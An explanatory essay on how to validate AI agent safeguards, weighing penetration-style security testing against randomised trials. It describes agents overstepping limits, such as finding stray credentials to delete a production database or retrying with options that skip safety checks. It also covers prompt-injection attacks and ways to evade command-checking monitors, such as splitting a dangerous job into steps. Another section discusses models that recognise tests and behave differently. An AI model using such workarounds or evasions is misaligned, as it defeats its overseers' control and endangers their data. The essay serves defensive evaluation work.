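# Security engineering and clinical trials as precedents for validating AI agent safeguards

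## What agent safeguards do and why their testing needs a precedent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines it similarly. An agent's mistakes, unlike a chatbot's, have effects outside the conversation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the AI system reads. The attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent run code or send private data to a stranger.

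Developers therefore surround agents with safeguards, meaning any measures that block, delay, limit or reverse an agent's harmful actions. Many safeguards exist, but there is much less agreement on how to show that one works. Two older practices offer a model. Security engineers attack a system to find its flaws, while drug companies and makers of automated vehicles count outcomes among people who use the product. The same safeguard can count as tested under one practice and untested under the other.

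### Actions that nobody can take back

Safeguards matter most for irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with great difficulty. Deleting a database that has no backup is the standard case, but many others are less obvious. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: a full record of that state must exist, the person or agent doing the repair must already have the power to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An email fails the last condition once its recipient has read it. A file edit may meet all three, but restoring the old copy can still erase whatever a colleague has added since.

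Waghmare and Sufi sort agent tools into five classes, from R0 for read-only calls to R4 for disclosures to outsiders and anything their software does not recognise. Of the 536 tools in their registry, 203 are outside R0, and 115 of those are in R4. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 put the tool in a higher class. Many of the differences concerned who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have been watching. A safeguard that intervenes only for irreversible actions depends on someone having answered those questions correctly.

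### The kinds of safeguard

An approval step pauses the agent until a person agrees to the action. It tends to become less effective with repeated use. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which too many prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex and too few let irreversible damage through. A permission limit restricts what the agent's tools and credentials can do, for example by letting it read a table but not delete from it. A sandbox, or isolated environment, restricts the agent's access to files and networks. OpenAI and Anthropic use both approval steps and sandboxes, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026).

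An automatic check is a program, often another AI model, that examines each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Rollback saves a copy of the affected data before a risky action so that someone can restore it afterwards. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a rollback system for agents but acknowledges that saved copies may not help with sent emails or calls to outside services. It recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

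These measures fail in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum separates deterministic controls, which apply a fixed rule every time, from probabilistic ones, which catch some share of cases. If a credential lacks permission to delete, every deletion attempted with it fails, and the tester mainly needs to check whether the agent can find another credential. A probabilistic control such as an AI classifier has an error rate even when nobody is trying to evade it.

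### A customer database, and three ways to lose it

Suppose a company has an agent maintain its customer database by merging duplicate records, correcting addresses and archiving closed accounts. A check between the agent and the database holds every destructive command until an employee approves it. Harm can still come from an accident, an attack or a workaround.

In an accident, the agent makes a mistake. For example, when asked to delete last month's test records, it might confuse the live customer table with the test copy and issue a delete command. The check holds the command for approval, but an employee who has already approved forty similar requests that day approves this one too. Alternatively, the agent might issue a command that overwrites every address with a blank, which never reaches the employee because it is not technically a deletion. Sorting commands by their appearance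 is unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a query beginning with SELECT, the database keyword for reading, may not be read-only, because it can call functions that do other things.

In an attack, an outsider or a user manipulates the agent. For example, someone submits a complaint form with instructions buried in the comments field. The agent reads the complaint and follows the instructions, which tell it to copy the customer table to an outside address. The command passes the check because copying destroys nothing. Qi and colleagues cite a similar flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the product.

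In a workaround, the agent gets round a restriction to finish its task. For example, a check might hold a deletion for approval. When nobody answers, the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it to send the deletion directly to the company that hosts the database, a route the check does not cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder behaviour of the same type. Claude models used link-shortening services to get round limits in a web-fetching tool, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

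The database example closely resembles a real incident. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single call also wiped the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The hosting company, Railway, published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the delete command to Railway's programming interface. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the programming interface deleted data immediately. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway recovered the data and extended the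 48-hour delay to the interface.

This was partly an accident, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent took it for a reasonable step in fixing something else. It also resembles a workaround, because the token let the agent get past protections Railway had already built, though nothing in Railway's account suggests the agent was trying to avoid the delay.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a safeguard for its coding agent Claude Code, divides the causes a little differently, into honest mistakes, prompt injection, overeager behaviour and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Overeager behaviour covers most workarounds and some accidents. In one logged case, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skips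 the check. A misaligned model would be an attacker with all of the agent's access, though Anthropic wrote that it did not then see such models in practice.

### Misses, false blocks and the trouble with a single score

A safeguard can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that it lets through, and a false block is a legitimate action that it stops. Neither error rate means much alone, because a safeguard that blocked every action would have no misses but would make the agent useless.

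Auto mode, the Claude Code safeguard, shows the trade-off between blocking harmless commands and missing dangerous ones. It hands most approvals to a second AI model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to approve a command. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reviews whatever the first flags. Anthropic found that the fast pass alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real commands from its own staff and missed 6.6% of 52 overeager actions collected from real sessions. Adding the slower pass cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

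Such figures describe efficacy, or how well a measure works under test conditions. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use, and the two can differ a good deal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has evidence of both kinds. For efficacy, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, swapped the text of one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

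That is a poor result for human approval, and it bears directly on the employee in the database example, though it is harder to say how far it applies. The testers may have been careless because they had no files of their own at stake, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. For ordinary use, Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the people or their work.

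Anthropic also had outsiders attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with auto mode on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This is little evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average with no added safeguard. The test was also static, meaning that it used a fixed list of attacks, which Trajectory Labs had tuned against an older model. An adaptive attacker would study the safeguard and change the attack until it worked.

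Auto mode has let through 17% of overeager actions, 11% of planted commands, 7% of Apollo's attacks and none of Trajectory's. Anthropic changed the software between some of these tests, but the rates differ mostly because the tests measured different things. A company that wants to know whether auto mode will protect its customer database has to decide which of these groups its future cases will resemble.

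### Choosing a reference class

Statisticians call the group of past cases used to judge a new one a reference class. An insurer pricing a policy for a forty-year-old skydiver would estimate a different risk from the records of forty-year-olds than from the records of skydivers. For agent safeguards, the reference class is the older testing practice that a developer uses as a model, and the choice of practice determines in advance what will count as proof.

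If the database check handles 10,000 commands in a month and misses nothing harmful, a trial designer would call that a promising start and would next compare companies that use the check with companies that don't. A security engineer would ask whether anyone had tried to get past the check, and would not count the month as a test if no one had. If a hired expert spends two days on the check and finds a way to disguise a delete command, the security engineer has a serious finding and a repair to make. For the trial designer, this is a single event produced on purpose, which gives no idea how many companies will lose data that way.

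Regulators and engineers in other fields have faced versions of this choice. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* examines eight of these fields and concludes that no analogy fits AI perfectly.

Trials estimate how much a measure reduces harm in a population. The strongest design is the randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns cases to receive the measure or not, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the measure. To test the database check this way, researchers might recruit a thousand companies, give the check to a random half, and count lost records in both halves over a year. They would also count false blocks, much as a drug trial records side effects. The result would be an average with a margin of error, applicable to companies like those in the trial while conditions stayed much the same. Evidence on automated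 vehicles uses similar reasoning, with miles driven and crashes in place of patients and illnesses.

Security testing looks for ways to get past a safeguard. It begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. For the database check, this might be an outsider who can submit complaint forms, wants the customer list, knows that the check exists and has a week to attack. The threat model also limits what the test covers. Hua and colleagues, who designed a scheme that pays users when an agent breaks a promise, assume that the agent may delete any records it can write to but cannot tamper with the software that does the recording, so their results offer no assurance against an agent that can. Within such limits, a company may hire experts for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, or run a bug bounty, which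 pays outsiders who find and report flaws. The company gets back a list of attacks that worked, each with something to fix. An empty list is harder to interpret, since it depends on who was looking and for how long.

This leaves three positions to test against the evidence. The first is that security engineering is the better model, because safeguards face attackers and resourceful agents that look for whatever the designers overlooked. The second is that clinical trials are the better model, because a company needs to know how much harm a safeguard prevents in ordinary use and how many false blocks it causes. The third is that each practice supports different claims, so a developer needs different evidence to show that a check halves accidental deletions than to show that it withstands a skilled attacker.

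## What samples and attackers can prove in theory

Part of the disagreement between trial designers and security engineers is about arithmetic and logic, and can be settled without an experiment. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 destructive commands to the check that guards the customer database, and the check blocks every one. It may still miss some commands, since a check that let through one in a million would almost certainly pass the same test. But the result does rule out high miss rates, and a quick calculation gives the cutoff.

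### What a clean run of tests proves

Let p be the check's true miss rate, the chance that it lets a given destructive command through. It holds one command with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent, holds n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For a check that missed 1% of commands, the chance of surviving 3,000 tests would be less than one in a trillion. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance of happening:

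(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound on the miss rate is 0.1%, or one command in a thousand.

The bound is the highest miss rate that the clean results do not rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be far lower. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that develops a gate for agent commands, illustrate the difference in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) with a common rule of thumb that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. By the exact equation, ten clean runs leave open a failure rate as high as 25.9% (3/n is too rough for so small a sample). But someone who began with no view about the rate would put the chance of failure on the eleventh run at only about 8%. The rule is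 weak because ten runs are too few to tell a flawless agent from one that gets a quarter of its actions wrong.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect appears only after the drug is on sale, regulatory guidance recommends this rule over counts of voluntary reports, even though the rule can make a rare effect look more common than it is.

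When bounding the miss rate, n is the number of harmful commands, not the number of all commands. In the earlier example, the check handled 10,000 commands in a month and missed nothing harmful. If only 20 of those commands were harmful, then n is 20 and the bound on the miss rate is 14%. The month's results also support the claim that harmful commands which get through make up less than 0.03% of all commands, as long as later months bring similar work.

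Testers also have to notice when a safeguard fails. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that reviewers who see a report of "zero events" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A tester who checks only for missing records would record no failure if an agent copied a customer table.

Independence is hard to achieve because testers tend to write a few templates and vary them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's research lab, gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten tests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones,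 and the bound nearly doubles to 0.19%. The correction is approximate, but the effect can be large. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed injections against Claude Code's auto mode would bound the success rate at 0.4% if they were all independent. But they consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and if every run of a scenario gives the same result, the bound is about 4%.

Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of inputs, however many tests it includes, puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. A safeguard could fail on a type of command that hardly appears in the test but makes up most of the real work. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmark scores therefore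 can't be read as failure rates for ordinary use, though the mismatch may not be a defect in a benchmark meant to imitate attackers.

A company's own logs contain the right mix of commands but have a different bias. Taneja and Weber note that when a person approves each action, the record may be clean only because the person caught the bad ones. If the company then removes the approver because of that record, it relies on a failure rate nobody has measured.

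### When someone keeps trying

Whether a miss rate of 0.1% is low enough depends on how many destructive commands the check will face. If each attempt gets through with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a safeguard misses 0.1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. This is the rule of three again, since the number of tests without a miss needed to rule out a given miss rate with 95% confidence is also the number of attempts that would give an attacker a 95% chance of success at that rate. The table shows both calculations, with test counts from Kaur.

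| Miss rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out at 95% | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9.5% |

To keep that chance to 5% over 1,000 attempts, the check would need a miss rate of about 0.005%, and demonstrating this would take roughly 58,000 tests without a miss. Makers of automated vehicles have the same problem, but they test over miles driven instead of commands.

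The formula applies to accidents as well. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% per action has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions, and will average five. Five failures may be tolerable if someone can reverse them, but even one is too many for a database without a backup. Their gate sorts actions into 33 classes and never lets 13 of them run unattended, however clean the record, because a clean record doesn't make an action easier to undo.

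The 63% figure understates the risk from an attacker, because an attacker can learn from failed attempts. Someone who sees the check hold a command can change whatever gave it away, so later attempts will be better than earlier ones. Without learning, dependence between attempts can lower the figure. If the check is a fixed program and one disguise in a thousand gets past it every time, someone who sends the same disguise a thousand times still has only a 0.1% chance of success. The formula also covers only the first success, which may be the only difficult one. Once a disguise works, its chance of working again is close to 100% until someone repairs the check, and the attacker can use it on every other company with the same product.

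The same learning affects how much evidence a skilled tester's failure provides. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred commands, each shaped by the response to the last, has run one trial. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose the expert would get past a seriously flawed check 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the expert fails, the odds that the check is seriously flawed drop by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), or nine. A fixed list of prompts meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much.

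But if an expert would beat both an acceptable check and an unacceptable one 90% of the time, we learn nothing when the expert fails, because failure is equally unlikely with either check. These percentages are illustrative, and Kaur finds that AI developers almost never report the real ones. For the database check, a company could estimate how often the expert beats an unacceptable check by providing a copy with a known hole and seeing how often the expert finds it. Estimating how often the expert beats an acceptable check is harder, because the company needs a check it already knows is acceptable.

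### Why nobody can observe security

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2016) argues more generally that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. A system could go ten years without a break-in and still have a hole that nobody has found or bothered to use.

Most security engineers would accept that nobody can confirm a system is secure. A less obvious consequence is that nobody can refute a claim that a countermeasure is necessary, meaning that any system without it is insecure. Refuting the claim would require a system that lacks the countermeasure and is known to be secure. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one, because someone might guess the short password tomorrow.

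Countermeasures therefore accumulate. A new attack, even an imagined one, is a reason to add a measure, and no observation can show that an existing measure is unnecessary. Herley mentions the advice to choose a different password for every account. Someone who followed it for 100 accounts, using random passwords of moderate strength, would have to remember 4,525 bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi.

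Agent safeguards could accumulate in the same way. A developer can add an approval prompt after every incident, and nobody can prove afterwards that the prompt wasn't needed. The burden falls on the employee who has to read them all. If people pay less attention as prompts multiply, as Anthropic's paid testers did, each unnecessary prompt also makes the useful ones less effective.

Herley extends the argument to the weaker claim that a measure improves security. Suppose companies with the database check lose data about as often as companies without it. A defender of the check can reply that it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference unless the ship sinks. The defender can also reply that attackers have so far found an easier way in, or that the study was too small. The last reply is often reasonable, because studying an attack that hits one user in a million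 each year would require following millions of users for several years. But if the defender will always have such a reply, evidence can't test the claim.

### Claims that evidence can test

As Herley acknowledges, the argument applies only to claims that a measure is necessary and to claims of improvement that come without any improvement in outcomes. A claim that a measure is sufficient can be disproved. If a company says that its check is enough to stop outsiders from deleting the customer table, one successful attack proves it wrong. Penetration testers try to find such an attack.

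A deadline also helps, because the asymmetry depends on an open-ended future. Once 2027 is over, a company will know whether anyone deleted its customer table that year, provided it can detect a deletion. This doesn't cover 2028, but many business decisions only need to hold for a year.

Claims about measured outcomes are also testable if whoever makes them states in advance when the countermeasure should make a difference. For example, one might claim that, among companies whose agents issue at least fifty destructive commands a year, those with the check lose fewer tables. A large enough study that found no difference would refute this. A trial can therefore give a company grounds for dropping a countermeasure, which attack tests can't. Anthropic's comparison of its paid testers with auto mode is evidence of this kind against relying on manual approval. In *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We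 Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), an IEEE interview, Herley recommended testing a policy by describing the evidence that would show it to be wrong, which is an argument for security engineers to borrow from trial designers.

A test run that includes a failure can still be evidence for the lower of two failure rates. Kaur considers a tester who runs 520 prompts to decide whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's figures, a run with no failures favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A run with one failure still favours it by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. A security engineer would see that one failure as a hole that needs repair. This is consistent with the tester's conclusion, because the engineer wants to know whether anyone can make the model fail, however rarely it happens.

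Stating a threat model is a more limited way around this problem. The company can write down its security goals, for instance that someone with access only to the complaint form can't cause a deletion, and testers can check each one. But they can't check that the list is complete, so a system that meets every goal may still lose data to an attack nobody listed.

Limits on the attacker work similarly. If a company assumes that an attacker can't steal an administrator's password, a break-in with a stolen password will expose the mistake. Herley notes that the opposite mistake is never exposed, so a company that overestimates what attackers can do keeps paying for defences it doesn't need. Vague limits don't help, because nobody can show that an attacker was "sufficiently motivated". Sometimes a company can enforce the limit itself. If it suspends an account after ten held commands, then k is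 10, and at a miss rate of 0.1% the chance of a success falls from 63% to 1%, although the attacker may open another account.

The strongest candidate is a permission with a formal proof behind it. Suppose the agent's credential has no right to delete, and engineers have proved that the database never carries out a deletion without that right. The proof covers every possible command, so the number of attempts no longer matters. However, Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that such a proof is about a mathematical model, and that only observation can establish whether the real system matches it. They still see value in a proof, because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions".

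*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core. Researchers proved that it kept confidential information from leaking between programs, using 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that secrets could leak through tiny differences in how long a program took to run, which the proved property didn't cover.

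For the database, the doubtful assumptions are easier to list. The agent may find a second credential, as the PocketOS agent did. It may also overwrite the addresses instead of deleting them. Böhme describes this general problem, in which an attacker obeys the precise definition of a rule but defeats its purpose. Taneja and Weber concede another weak assumption about their own gate. It runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that can run commands there could edit the configuration file that installs the gate. A tester can examine each of these possibilities, which is far more manageable than trying every command.

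### The average case and the worst case

Much depends on whether we measure a safeguard's average miss rate or its worst-case miss rate. Suppose the safeguard misses a fraction m_i of the commands of type i, which make up a share w_i of all commands. The average miss rate is the sum of w_i × m_i, and the worst-case miss rate is the largest m_i. A trial estimates the average for the shares its participants produce, but an attacker chooses the shares.

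Reiter (2026) makes the same distinction in *NLG Evaluation*, a review of how researchers test software that generates text. Researchers can estimate average performance from a representative sample, but a safety evaluation has to search for misbehaviour everywhere, including in unusual cases and under attack. Reiter adds that a medical system would be unacceptable if it gave good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output 0.1% of the time.

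The two quantities can differ greatly. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in 59 ways, using eight techniques. Their gate still detected the danger in 75% of cases, or 52% if each technique counts equally. It detected every command wrapped inside another command, but none of the three that split the job into separate steps, downloading a script first and running it later. Three cases are very few, but the reason for the failure is clear. The gate examines one command at a time, and no single step is dangerous by itself. An attacker who knew about splitting the job would have no reason to use any other technique. The company says it didn't design the gate to withstand such an attacker.

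A safeguard's average performance is a suitable measure for accidents, which arise from the ordinary mix of work. Attacks require measuring its worst-case performance, though usually against an attacker with limited resources. Böhme argues that one must assume any sufficiently large piece of software has exploitable flaws. If so, nearly every safeguard would fail against an attacker with unlimited resources, and a company could not use that test to choose between two of them.

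Neither quantity describes workarounds well. The agent isn't trying to do harm, but it may look for another route when a command is held, and the commands it tries next will be ones the check hasn't already stopped. A sample of its everyday commands would contain few of these. A better test would block the agent partway through many ordinary tasks and record what it does next, which combines a trial's sampling with an obstacle a security tester might choose.

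### Adaptation in medicine

Herley and van Oorschot reject the conclusion that ordinary scientific methods don't apply to security because it has intelligent opponents. Security engineers often say that such opponents make their field special because, unlike the storms that bridge-builders face, they adapt to better defenses. Herley and van Oorschot point out that the life sciences also have to deal with evolving pathogens.

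The comparison is fair for infectious disease. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because people use them, and influenza changes enough that manufacturers regularly revise the strains in the vaccine. An old trial of an antibiotic or a flu vaccine may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works today. Doctors treat the result as true of the strains then in circulation, watch for changes and test again. A company could treat a trial of an agent safeguard the same way, as evidence about the attackers and agents of a particular year.

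The analogy narrows the difference between the fields but doesn't eliminate it. Mutations are random, and a resistant strain has to spread from patient to patient. An attacker can study the safeguard's documentation, target a particular weakness and publish a working method within hours, so a year-long trial could be out of date before it ends. Attackers also choose their victims, so a safeguard with a low average miss rate could still fail the company an attacker targets. Much of medicine, such as the treatment of broken bones, has no adapting opponent, so its trials are a good precedent for testing safeguards against accidents but a poor one for testing them against attacks.

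### Agents that recognise a test

Security engineering and clinical trials both usually assume that the thing under test will behave the same way afterwards. A pill cannot detect whether the patient is in a trial, but an AI agent may infer from a customer database with only twelve customers that it is being tested, and act differently.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance, and that newer models were generally better at it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined reflected the distinction.

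It is less settled whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues studied 37 open models and found that hypothetical or test-like wording changed how some of them handled harmful requests. Most of the study's measures of test recognition and its effects were largely unrelated, but models that recognised tests better tended to be less resistant to such wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models which say they are in a test behave much as they would otherwise. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

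The error could also go in either direction. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has inferred that nothing real is at stake. A tester therefore can't correct for the error by adding a safety margin.

The rule of three assumes that test commands and real ones come from the same source. They no longer do, and a larger n doesn't fix that. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can exclude an adversary that leaves a system alone until it passes and interferes afterwards. It compares this to the devices that let cars pass emissions tests and pollute on the road. Penetration tests can also mislead. If an agent ignores a planted instruction because the scene looks staged, the safeguard may get credit for an attack it never had to stop. A trial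 inside working companies is less exposed to this problem because the agents are doing real work, but it has to wait for real harm to occur.

Developers can at least look for signs of the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing how often a model says it is being tested during evaluations with how often it says so in real use. A higher rate in evaluations suggests that they are unrealistic, but the report cautions that a model may recognize a test without saying so. Some safeguards depend less on whether the agent thinks it is being tested. If its credential lacks permission to delete, the agent can't use it to delete anything, whatever it believes about its situation. The uncertainty is mostly about what the agent will attempt and, when an AI model does the checking, what that model will catch.

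## Randomised trials and drug approval

A low miss rate doesn't show that a safeguard prevents much harm, because the company might have lost little data without it. Doctors face the same problem when patients recover after taking a drug, since some would have recovered anyway. The standard solution is a randomised trial. Drug approval adds a regulator who can keep the drug off the market until the results are good enough. Trials can be run without a regulator, and a regulator can require other kinds of test, so one may apply to AI agents better than the other.

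### How a drug trial works

Before enrolling anyone in a trial of a drug that might prevent strokes, researchers write down which patients they will accept, how many they need, which outcome they will count (such as a stroke within two years) and how they will analyse it. If they chose the outcome afterwards, they could look through twenty outcomes and find, on average, one statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level even if the drug did nothing.

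A computer assigns each patient at random to the drug or to a comparison, usually a placebo or the standard treatment. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If doctors chose instead, they might give the new drug to their sickest patients and make it look worse than it is.

Where possible, neither the patients nor the doctors judging the outcomes know which treatment each patient is getting. Without this blinding, a doctor might count an ambiguous dizzy spell as a stroke in one group but not in the other.

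At the end of the trial, researchers compare the groups as randomly assigned, including patients who stopped taking their pills. People who take every pill tend to look after themselves in other ways too, so researchers who compared only those patients would attribute the benefits of their other habits to the drug.

Long trials also need rules for stopping early, in case the drug turns out to be harmful or so effective that withholding it would be wrong. An independent committee reviews the results at set times and applies a stricter significance threshold than 5%. If researchers tested at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant result, a drug with no effect would appear to make a difference about 14% of the time.

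*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the usual sequence of trials for drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I looks for toxic effects in people without the disease. Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in people who have it, and phase III is normally the largest. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell the drug. It often requires further studies after approval, known as phase IV, but companies don't always deliver them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

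Even a good trial leaves some questions about a drug unanswered. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases if a million people took the drug. Trials often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug later anyway. Regulators collect reports of adverse events after approval partly for these reasons. A trial may also measure a substitute for what patients care about. For example, regulators approve many cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, which researchers can measure sooner than survival.

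### A trial of the database check

In the earlier example, a trial gave the database check to a random half of a thousand companies. The outcome could be any task that ends with customer records permanently lost or disclosed. A reviewer who doesn't know which companies have the check would judge each suspected case. Little more blinding is possible, because the employees who approve commands will know that their company has the check.

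The number of tasks depends on how rare the harm is. Let p₁ be the chance that a task causes harm without the check and p₂ the chance with it. The number of tasks needed in each arm, or half, of the trial is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which limits how often a useless check appears to make a difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is as large as the researchers expect. Suppose that one task in 10,000 causes harm and that the check halves this. Then p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00005, so

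n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00015 / 0.00005² = 7.85 × 60,000 ≈ 471,000

Nearly all tasks in a trial of an AI agent safeguard will end without incident, so the evidence comes from the few that cause harm. To detect that a check halves the rate of harm, a trial needs roughly seventy harmful events in total, with about 47 expected in the arm without the check and 24 in the arm with it. If harm occurred in one task in a million without the check, each arm would need 47 million tasks.

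Few drug trials could enrol 471,000 patients per arm, but a trial of AI agents can include that many tasks. With 500 companies in each arm, each company would need to contribute about 940 tasks over a year, or fewer than three a day. The agents' logs would record most of the data, without the need for clinic visits.

However, the calculation treats tasks as independent, and one company with a careless set-up may account for several losses. Kaur's correction for tests that share a template also works for tasks that share a company. If the correlation between tasks at the same company is only 0.001, the trial needs about 970 companies in each arm instead of 500. Keeping 500 companies in each arm would require about 16,000 tasks per company, because each additional task at the same company adds less information.

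False blocks are much easier to study because they are more common. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate commands, about 15,000 independent commands would be enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points. A trial could therefore measure how often the check wrongly blocks users long before it could measure how much harm the check prevents.

Instead of waiting for a harmful event, researchers could also insert a dangerous but secretly disarmed command into each company's queue, much as Anthropic's research vendor did with its paid testers, and count how many get through. If one version of the check misses 20% of these commands and another misses 10%, the formula requires only about 200 commands per arm. However, the researchers choose the commands, so the result may not hold for those that cause losses in ordinary work.

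### Trials of security training

Researchers have already run randomised trials of this kind on office workers. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving up a password. Many employers send fake ones and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training helps at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation.

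The trial covered 19,789 employees, whom the organisation randomly divided into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, employees who clicked on a fake phishing email saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. In the other four groups, they saw a training page, either static or interactive, with either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them. Each employee received one fake email a month for eight months, in one of four randomly assigned sequences drawn from ten emails. Each group needed an estimated 2,693 people for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. This is far fewer than 471,000 because clicking on a fake email is much more common than losing a database.

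The groups that received training clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for the email, the month and other factors, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%. The effect is probably real but small. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once.

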